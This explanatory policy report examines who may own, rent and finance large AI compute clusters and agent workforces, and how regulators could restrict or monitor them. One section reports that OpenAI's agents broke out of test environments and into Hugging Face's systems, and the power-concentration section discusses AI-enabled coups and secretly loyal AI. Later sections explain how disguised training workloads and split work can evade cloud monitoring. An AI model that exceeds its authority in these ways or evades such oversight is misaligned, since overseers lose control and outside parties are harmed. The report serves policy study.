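# Who may finance and own large private AI compute and agent workforces, and how that could be restricted

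## Compute clusters and agent workforces, and who owns them now

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies buy the chips by the thousand, install them in data centres, and either use the capacity themselves or rent it to others. The same chips can run AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps, with access to software tools, accounts or other systems. An agent workforce is a large number of agents that one person or organisation uses to do work that staff would otherwise do.

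Whoever controls enough chips can therefore command a good deal of labour without employing many people, which is one reason why some people want to limit who may own, finance or rent them. Some limits already exist. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that requires a licence when overseas data centres supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. (The text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, following an executive order.)

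### Chips, clusters and agents

An AI chip is a processor that performs many calculations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to render images. *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, in Khaleej Times, says GPUs are useful for AI because they can process different pieces of data at once. Nvidia sells most of these GPUs, and Google, Amazon and Huawei have their own AI chips.

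A cluster is a set of chips, in one data centre or several, linked so that they can work on one job. The links matter most in training, when a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Thousands of chips share this work, and they have to exchange results constantly because they are all adjusting the same weights. To run a finished model, the operator loads a copy of the weights onto one chip or a small group of chips, and each copy can work independently of the others. Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so the same hardware can do both, and an operator switches between them by changing the software.

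Developers do shift capacity in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and about half for serving its products, whereas research and training had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much AI compute exists and who has it, and produces most of the public figures on the subject.

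A legal test that looks for linked chips suits training better than it suits an agent workforce, whose owner could spread it over many small sites. A hundred copies of a model on a hundred unconnected servers can get through as much separate work as a hundred copies in one hall. Physical closeness is also a poor guide to whether chips are linked. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one AI data centre if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them.

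Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines the elements of competing definitions that are relevant to a system's potential economic and scientific impact, without choosing among the definitions. It uses "autonomy" narrowly, to mean automation without a human in the loop, and does not imply that the software has a will of its own.

### Measuring compute

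US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies by bit length to prevent shorter numbers alone from raising the score. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

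For Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the common yardstick, the published speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the figure that Epoch AI uses in *Largest AI Data Center*. It already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the 2 drops out:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

A TPP calculated from a sales brochure may be twice the correct figure, because Nvidia also advertises a speed for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. The TPP formula uses only the speed for dense data.

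The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at access to more than 12 million TPP in total, whether at one data centre or across linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s, close to the TechCrunch figure of about 750 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped many countries at 790 million TPP, which the same conversion puts at 49,900 H100s, consistent with the estimate of nearly 50,000 that Khaleej Times quoted. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one formally rescinds it.

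Epoch AI instead measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so about 330 TPUv7s would reach the 12 million TPP threshold. Both measures describe peak performance, and actual performance varies with the job.

A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers has grown by about 62% a year, while their release prices have risen by about 15%. Speed per dollar has grown by about 41% a year. If that continues, the cost of reaching a threshold set in TPP will halve roughly every two years, and buyers who are far below it now will reach it without spending more than they do today.

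### From chips to agents

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rough estimate of how many agents a cluster can run at once follows from the rate at which its chips produce tokens:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use ÷ tokens per second per agent

If 10,000 chips each produce 1,000 tokens per second when busy, and are busy half the time, they produce 5 million tokens per second on average. That is enough for 100,000 agents that each use 50 tokens per second.

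All four inputs are illustrative. The number of chips is the easiest to improve, because Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The table uses those estimates, keeps the other three inputs unchanged, and assumes that all of the capacity goes to agents, although no developer uses all its capacity that way.

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Agents at once |
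|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 758 | 7,580 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 6.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 10.0 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 11.9 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 15.8 million |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17.4 million |

OpenAI used half of its compute for running models in 2025. If it gave agents only that half, its figure would fall to about 8.7 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total capacity is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a less than twofold range.

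The other inputs are much less certain. A large model yields fewer tokens per chip than a small one. Agents that reason at length use many more tokens per second than agents that spend most of their time waiting for a web page or a human reply. Suppose, again for illustration, that throughput could lie anywhere from 300 to 3,000 tokens per second per chip, the share of time in use from 0.3 to 0.7, and each agent's use from 20 to 100 tokens per second. The same 10,000 chips could then support as few as 9,000 agents or as many as 1.05 million. A regulator who limited chips in order to limit agents could not say within a factor of 100 how many agents the limit allowed, unless the owner also disclosed which models it was running and how heavily.

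Using TPP to estimate the number of agents adds another error. The speed at which a chip generates text often depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, and memory speed has improved more slowly, by about 23% a year in the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. A new chip with twice the TPP of an old one may well run fewer than twice as many agents.

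It is harder to establish how many agents the laboratories run, partly because agents are difficult to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code and documents in its early years and began using chatbots for short pieces of code in 2023. By May 2026, by the company's own figures, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, but that share of output can't be converted into a number of agents. On the illustrative inputs, a laboratory could run 30,000 agents at a time with only 3,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.25% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

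### The parties between the chipmaker and the customer

Many parties are involved in earning revenue from an H100 chip. Nvidia sells it, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers and resells them. A lender may finance the purchase and take the chips as collateral. The legal owner may be a well-known technology company or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one project's assets and debts. An operator runs the site and powers, cools and repairs the machines. A cloud tenant rents the capacity. A model developer supplies the model, and is often the tenant as well. The agent user sets the agents a task, and the customer pays for the result.

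One company can fill most of these roles. Google designs and owns its chips, runs them in its own data centres, develops models on them and sells the use of those models. In other cases, more companies are involved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller specialist cloud firms and then rents it to its own customers. Colossus 1, a very large data centre, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI lists the data centre's user as Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI.

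The question "Who owns this cluster?" can therefore have several true answers. Legal title belongs to the company named on the purchase documents or the register. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the asset, possibly through several holding companies. Control is the practical power to decide what the chips run and to switch them off, and it can be divided among several parties. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes data centres in which different parties own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, manage its digital security and have access to the computing power.

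Access is the right to run work on the chips, and a tenant can have it without any of the other rights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. The right to revenue is also separate. A lender receives interest, a cloud company receives rent, and an agent user receives what its customers pay. An investor can buy a share of any of this income without controlling what the machines do.

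A restriction has to apply to one or more of these. The November 2026 rule shows how they combine. It is triggered by access to computing power. Whether it covers a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, and data centres must look into direct and indirect ownership or control to find out. If a data centre begins to supply such a customer after the chips have arrived, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain a licence. A company could therefore comply with every rule about who may buy chips and still need a licence to rent them to such a customer.

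### Who holds the compute now

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. The November 2026 rule is aimed at that rented capacity.

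In these estimates, Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria. It warns that outside investors may own part of what it lists under a technology company's name, often through a joint venture or special-purpose vehicle. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre is one such case. The figures are a fair guide to which companies control the hardware, but not to who legally owns it or who would bear the loss if a project failed. They also stop at the end of 2025, before a year of very heavy construction.

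A ranking by use looks quite different from one by ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* places them among the largest users of compute in the world. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The five developers in the table above used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were running, so the five developers were using between 30% and 40% of the total. A rule that applied only to owners would reach two of the three largest users in that group only through the companies they rent from.

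The computing hardware at the largest single sites can now draw more power than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. The order of the first two is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all, with about 2,263 MW planned for 2028.

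Much less is known about smaller owners. About 24% of the world's AI compute, close to 5 million H100-equivalents, lies outside the five big American companies and the Chinese ones. SpaceXAI and the specialist cloud firms account for part of it. The rest belongs to companies, governments and individuals that the public data mostly do not name. Epoch AI's survey of sites generally starts at about 100 MW. A cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold, which now triggers a US licence for certain foreign customers, would need only about 1 MW, judging by the power that OpenAI's fleet draws for its size. A private owner could therefore hold dozens of times the threshold amount and appear in none of these rankings.

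## Arguments for and against restricting private owners

People who want to restrict private owners of AI compute mostly give one of four reasons: an owner with enough agents might gain power that nobody can check, agents might keep running without effective supervision, hostile states might obtain computing power through private companies, or the public might receive too little of the income that agents earn. These reasons support different rules. For example, a ceiling on how much one person may own would still allow small foreign customers, and banning those customers would not limit a domestic billionaire.

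### Power without employees

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could seize control of a country using future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup.

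Their argument begins with the fact that rulers depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power in a coup handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, was puzzled that a small part of an army can still carry out a coup. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, answered that soldiers want to be on the winning side. If a tenth of the army storms the main buildings and announces victory on the radio, and nobody contradicts it, the rest may fall in behind a leader whom most of them dislike. The need for cooperation is therefore a fairly weak barrier to taking power but a stronger one to governing afterwards, which is where AI could make the bigger difference.

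Employees of a private company have a milder form of the same power. They can resign, refuse an order or go to a regulator. An owner who replaces them with agents no longer faces that risk.

It is much less certain that agents can replace the people who might refuse. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation, and that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war may not offer. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) finds the path to large-scale replacement of civilian labour far more uncertain than business rhetoric suggests. On the military side, Davidson replies that a coup would not require full replacement. It could succeed if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Automation of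 office work is further along, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but Anthropic still has its staff, and running a company or a ministry without staff would require much more than writing code.

The agents would also have to obey their owner. *AI-Enabled Coups* distinguishes AI that openly answers to one person from AI with a secret loyalty, which would appear to serve the law while advancing a hidden agenda. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article by a co-author of the report, raises the objection that people may be afraid to attempt a coup with an AI system if they suspect it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. That fear would not deter someone who wrongly believed the agents were loyal, and the result could be worse for everyone, including that person.

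Finally, the owner would need a large lead over everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that five companies already control the foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on, and that this concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse. But five competitors can restrain one another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the largest of the developers in the previous section, was using only about 11% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available ways to correct it would fail.

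The usual explanation for how one developer could get far ahead is that AI will automate AI research, so the leading developer's systems would improve faster than its rivals' and its lead would grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country could make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation while its influence lasted. 80,000 Hours concedes that if this feedback is weak, no developer could get and keep a big lead. Most of the disagreement is about how strong the feedback will be, which nobody has settled. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* gives a 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. This figure is a judgement, because there is no record of such coups from which to calculate a rate.

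Even someone who accepts all of this may doubt that ownership limits are the remedy. 80,000 Hours lists policies such as auditing models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do, and sharing access to the best systems widely where that is safe. None of them limits how much compute one owner may hold. 80,000 Hours also considers whether concentration could make AI safer, because a developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on precautions, but answers that the struggle to reach that position could raise the stakes and make powerful actors more reckless.

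### Agents without effective supervision

The safety argument for restricting private owners is that some agents will do things nobody authorised. These agents need compute to keep running, and somebody has to pay for it, so a government that controls who may hold compute and money can cut them off.

There is now good evidence that agents exceed their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, a research model that it had used only internally was mainly responsible, and the agents had also gained internet access and entered other outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning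 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI's models were breaking out of their test environments, which the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI was running these tests on its own models, with compute it was entitled to use, and it would have met almost any requirement for owning or renting AI chips. A rule that applied only to owners might not have covered OpenAI, because it rents most of its capacity. A rule about payments would not have applied, because the agents did not have to earn or spend money to keep running. A size limit could have prevented the tests only if it had been low enough to stop OpenAI from developing the model.

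A public register of owners would not have shown Hugging Face who was attacking it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A register lists who has chips but does not link those chips to an intruder on a particular network. Know-your-agent checks, which identify the person or company behind an agent, are closer to what Hugging Face needed, but agents that were already exceeding their authority might not have identified themselves.

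A licence might have helped if it had required safeguards such as secure test environments and outside inspection, and if a regulator could have withdrawn it. A government could attach the same conditions to developing or testing a model, whoever owned the chips. Most proposals made after the incident take a similar approach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to establish the root causes of such behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

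Supporters of ownership rules could fairly answer that this was an easy case, because OpenAI admitted responsibility, gave outsiders access and has enough money to pay damages if sued. If the same agents had been running on chips owned by an anonymous shell company, Hugging Face might never have learned whose they were, and nobody would have known which data centre to switch off. This is a stronger reason to require large owners and tenants to disclose who they are than to limit how much compute they may have.

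Compute restrictions are also less effective against small groups of agents than against large ones. Under the previous section's illustrative assumptions, one H100 can support ten agents, and a cluster too small to trigger the November 2026 remote-access rule could support thousands. An agent that can break into other people's systems might also use stolen computing power. A threshold low enough to cover these cases would apply to a great many ordinary businesses.

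Requiring every agent to have a human owner does not guarantee that the owner will supervise it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. An owner would not naturally be inclined to let agents spend the company's assets on goals the owner does not share, but might rationally allow some of this spending, as a kind of salary, if the company is performing well. Supervision would be harder to ensure if the agents paid their own costs.

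One safety concern depends on the size of the providers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through software interfaces, so a failure in one of these services could affect many companies at once. Spreading chip ownership among more owners would do little to reduce this risk if the new owners all ran the same three companies' models.

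### Hostile states

The argument about hostile states depends first on how much compute is worth to a government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and uses it to stop every other AI programme by force. A sceptic can reply that ordinary compute brings only ordinary advantages. But the argument does not depend on superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to, and a government could order agents to carry out similar attacks.

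The case for restriction also depends on private companies being a useful route to that compute. Chinese companies own only a small part of the world's AI compute, so access to other people's data centres could add a good deal to what they have. A determined government could instead smuggle chips or make its own. Both take time and money, so a restriction that only causes delay may still be worthwhile if the delay harms the hostile state more than the restriction harms everyone else. The length of the delay has to be estimated from evidence, and it will change as domestic chips improve.

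These arguments support refusing certain buyers and tenants, but not restricting private owners in general. Because such a buyer would probably use a company that looked harmless, they also support asking all large owners and tenants who controls them, which burdens many companies in order to find a few.

Keeping compute away from foreign companies leaves more of it under the leading country's control, which is in some tension with the argument about concentrated power. 80,000 Hours recommends building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more actors have the power to run AI systems. A rule that distinguished carefully between allies and adversaries could serve both aims, but one that simply favoured domestic owners would increase the concentration.

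### The public's share

If agents do work that people used to do, a larger share of income will go to the owners of the agents and chips, and a smaller share to workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows why this need not make workers poorer. Suppose workers receive 60 of a total output of 100. If agents raise output to 150 while the workers' share falls to half, wages rise from 60 to 75 and owners' income rises from 40 to 75. The paper finds that, in a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, the wage-maximising labour share depends only on capital per worker. A policy that protects labour's share can therefore reduce wages.

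That result assumes competition, which is open to doubt in a market where five companies hold most of the compute. The paper also warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops this concern by comparing AI with oil. It argues that a government funded by oil revenue needs its citizens' work less and so has less reason to look after them, and that the same could become true of a government funded by taxes on AI capital. The comparison has weaknesses. The paper names Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its being a high-income country. *Resolving the automation paradox* offers a counterexample in Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a sovereign wealth fund. Norway was an established democracy before it had oil revenue, which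 suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a great deal. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Those who fear gradual disempowerment reply that governments will respond less to voters whose labour they no longer need.

The public's claim also needs a basis other than the owners' wealth. One possible basis is that the owners' models depend on information that other people produced. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people bargain collectively over that information. It argues that making all information public would not solve the problem, because public information also creates opportunities to concentrate power. An owner can object that once people have been paid collectively for their information, the public has no further claim on chips that investors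 paid for.

Even a valid claim to the income does not require limits on who may own the machines. A token tax would raise money from the use of models, whoever owned them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests spreading the benefits through cooperatives and companies accountable to more stakeholders. A public fund, like the one in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, could also do this. A tax is simpler, but it gives the public no say in what the agents do, and a later government can repeal it. People have little reason to prefer ownership limits unless they want some control over the machines and not only a share of the money.

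### The case against restriction

The most immediate objection to restricting ownership is economic. If only licensed companies may own large clusters, fewer buyers will bid for chips that a lender seizes after a default, so the chips may sell for less. Suppose a lender will advance 70% of the price it expects the chips to fetch. If that price drops from $60 million to $40 million, the loan falls from $42 million to $28 million, and the borrower has to find the other $14 million elsewhere or build less. Amazon could also absorb the fixed costs of a licence more easily than a start-up could, so licensing could increase concentration even if it is intended to prevent it.

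There is little measured evidence on how large these effects would be, and not everyone sees slower investment as a drawback. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop the training of dangerously powerful systems, with the aim of slowing development at the frontier. Some oversight could also help new companies. The economist Diane Coyle, one of nineteen experts behind a report presented in University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence: Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* (2024), argues that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities restrain the largest technology companies. The experts acknowledge that compute policies could have negative economic effects, leak proprietary data and hamper beneficial AI development.

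A second objection to restricting private owners is that an official who can decide who may own compute can also deny it to a newspaper or a political opponent. 80,000 Hours accepts that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Davidson considers established democracies fairly robust against military coups, but less so against elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on themselves, as in Venezuela and Hungary. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes safeguards for state uses of AI that would also suit a licensing authority: powers that expire automatically, independent boards that can revoke authorisations, and compulsory public reports. A leader who is already dismantling courts could dismantle these safeguards too, but they would probably last longer if several bodies had to agree before anyone could refuse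 or withdraw a licence.

Property rights are a further obstacle, especially to forced sales and seizures, which take away what owners already have, and less so to limits on future purchases. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process before the government deprives anyone of property, and compensation when it takes property for public use. Due process is required even when the government acts on security grounds. In 2014 a US appeals court ruled in favour of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell several wind-farm projects, because the government had not given it the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. Chip owners could expect at least the same protection. Because this makes quick action difficult, supporters of a rule aimed at dangerous agents may want a temporary power to switch machines off, with a hearing soon afterwards.

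Owners may also move abroad. Agents can work for a customer in one country from small data centres in another, so a domestic ownership rule would be fairly easy to escape. Chips are harder to move unnoticed. The Cambridge experts argue that compute is a good target for regulation because people must physically possess it and a few companies dominate the supply chain, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. A country that controls part of that supply chain can attach conditions that still apply when the chips are overseas, as the United States does with its remote-access rule. Most countries have no such influence and would need an international agreement. The experts also warn that tracking could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

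Then there is the problem that any fixed threshold ages. Hardware becomes cheaper, as the previous section explained, and developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold *T*₀ has to fall as well in order to cover the same capability after *t* years:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ

Suppose the requirement halves every year. After three years, a threshold of 12 million TPP would have to fall to 1.5 million, or about 95 H100s. If hardware costs also halved every two years, a cluster at the new threshold would cost less than a twentieth of what a cluster at the original threshold cost three years earlier.

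Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that efficiency gains would soon make a fixed threshold obsolete. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, using broad tests of capability to see when new models match old ones with less computing. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its thresholds without full parliamentary approval. But frequent reductions would bring more and more small owners under the rule, and the Cambridge experts recommend excluding small-scale computing. Such thresholds also mostly concern training. A commonly cited one, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, applies to the total used to train one model, so an owner could run a large agent workforce on finished models for years without reaching it.

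The ageing of a compute ceiling matters less if the aim is to stop one owner from dominating the others. Better software that everyone can use does not widen any owner's lead, so a government could set the ceiling as a share of the world's compute and would not have to lower it each year. But it would have to know the world total and how much each owner controlled. Even for OpenAI, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for compute is about 75% above the bottom.

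## How renting compute differs from owning the hardware

A government can find out much more about rented compute than about owned compute, because a renter deals with its provider for as long as it uses the chips, while a buyer may never deal with the seller again. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares the two as targets for US export controls. The seller of a chip can check who the buyer is, but has no oversight of later transfers and cannot monitor how the chip is used. A cloud provider can keep checking its customers' identities, see how much compute each one uses, and reduce or end the service.

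According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice, even for chips already installed abroad. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires, as a condition of certain chip exports to China, that the final recipient screen its remote users. A government can therefore attach conditions that still apply after the sale, but it depends on the owner to comply or on someone else to notice a violation.

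A cloud provider can close an account within minutes, but its contract with a large customer may not allow it to. Anthropic rents all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In May 2026 Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The terms later became longer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found from Anthropic's October filing that one agreement allowed notice only from January 2027 and another only from March 2027. A regulator who wanted the machines stopped sooner would need legal powers to override such terms. If the user owns the machines, the regulator has no provider to instruct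 and must order the owner to stop, send someone to the site, or get the electricity supplier to disconnect it.

Renting and owning also leave different records. A provider's bills show which machines a customer had and for how many hours, and its account files may hold names, identity documents, bank details and the internet addresses people logged in from. Buying hardware leaves an invoice, perhaps a customs declaration, and whatever logs the owner decides to keep. Investigators who traced a break-in like the one at Hugging Face to a cloud company's machine could ask the company which customer was using it. If they traced it to a private data centre, they would have to ask the owner, who might be the suspect.

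### What a provider can infer about the work

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers could learn without reading their customers' code or data. Providers already collect account details, billing records, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Some also record how busy each chip is. Customers can falsify many account details but can hardly alter the billing records. A provider may therefore know exactly how much compute it supplied but be wrong about who received it.

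A provider can infer the type of work from the customer's order and the chips' activity. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. Training also tends to keep the chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet, while the load from running a finished model usually varies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with an automated classification, and investigate when the result is uncertain.

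The amount of compute follows from the billing records:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If a customer rents 5,000 of them for 90 days and achieves 34% of the peak, the share that Heim and colleagues assume, the total is:

5,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

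The formula above estimates the total computation the customer could have done with the chips, so no single training run can have used more unless the customer achieved more than 34% of the chips' peak speed. The estimate depends a good deal on its assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, whereas the formula gives about 38,000, presumably because they assumed a lower peak speed. A provider that measures how busy the chips are can replace the assumed 34% with a better figure.

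Classifying the work is less reliable than counting the operations. Earlier classifiers distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues note that the researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that nobody had systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari then did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using basic readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. They used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so it is uncertain how well the results would apply to a cluster of thousands.

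Even at the higher figure, the classifier would produce many false alarms, because it wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the other 980, so most of the flagged jobs would not be training runs. A flag may therefore be enough reason to question a customer, but not to cut one off.

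Some clues to whether chips are training a model or running one are weaker than they look. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models on 8-bit numbers, so short numbers don't rule out training. The patterns that distinguish the two also change as developers adopt new methods and chips.

A customer can also divide its work between providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the largest training runs. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above the compute used for existing models. This difficulty is much less reassuring for an agent workforce, which is easier to divide because it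 needs no fast links between sites.

A provider also cannot readily tell whether it is hosting agents. It may recognise that a customer is running finished models at scale, but Heim and colleagues say it cannot identify a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer using 5,000 chips to answer questions from the public could look much like one using them to run agents that trade shares or write software.

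The same measurements are harder to trust on owned hardware. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a cloud tenant controls only its own software, while an owner controls everything that runs on the machine and could change the readings before an inspector saw them. Their method would work on owned chips only if the hardware prevented tampering. Until regulators can rely on such hardware, an owner's figures are essentially self-reported. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise says that chips would need built-in meters to account for their own computing.

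### When owned hardware becomes visible

Outsiders mostly learn about privately owned chips when the owner buys them, imports them or constructs a building to house them. The manufacturer or reseller records the buyer, which may be a shell company. Imported chips pass through customs. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A new building needs permits and contractors, but a small cluster can go into an existing building.

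The next opportunity is the grid connection. Colossus 1 draws about 300 MW for its 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kW each, which suggests that 5,000 H100s would need about 7 MW. That is far too little for a site to be included in Epoch AI's survey, but well above the 500 kW threshold at which EU data centres must report their energy performance, according to Heim and colleagues.

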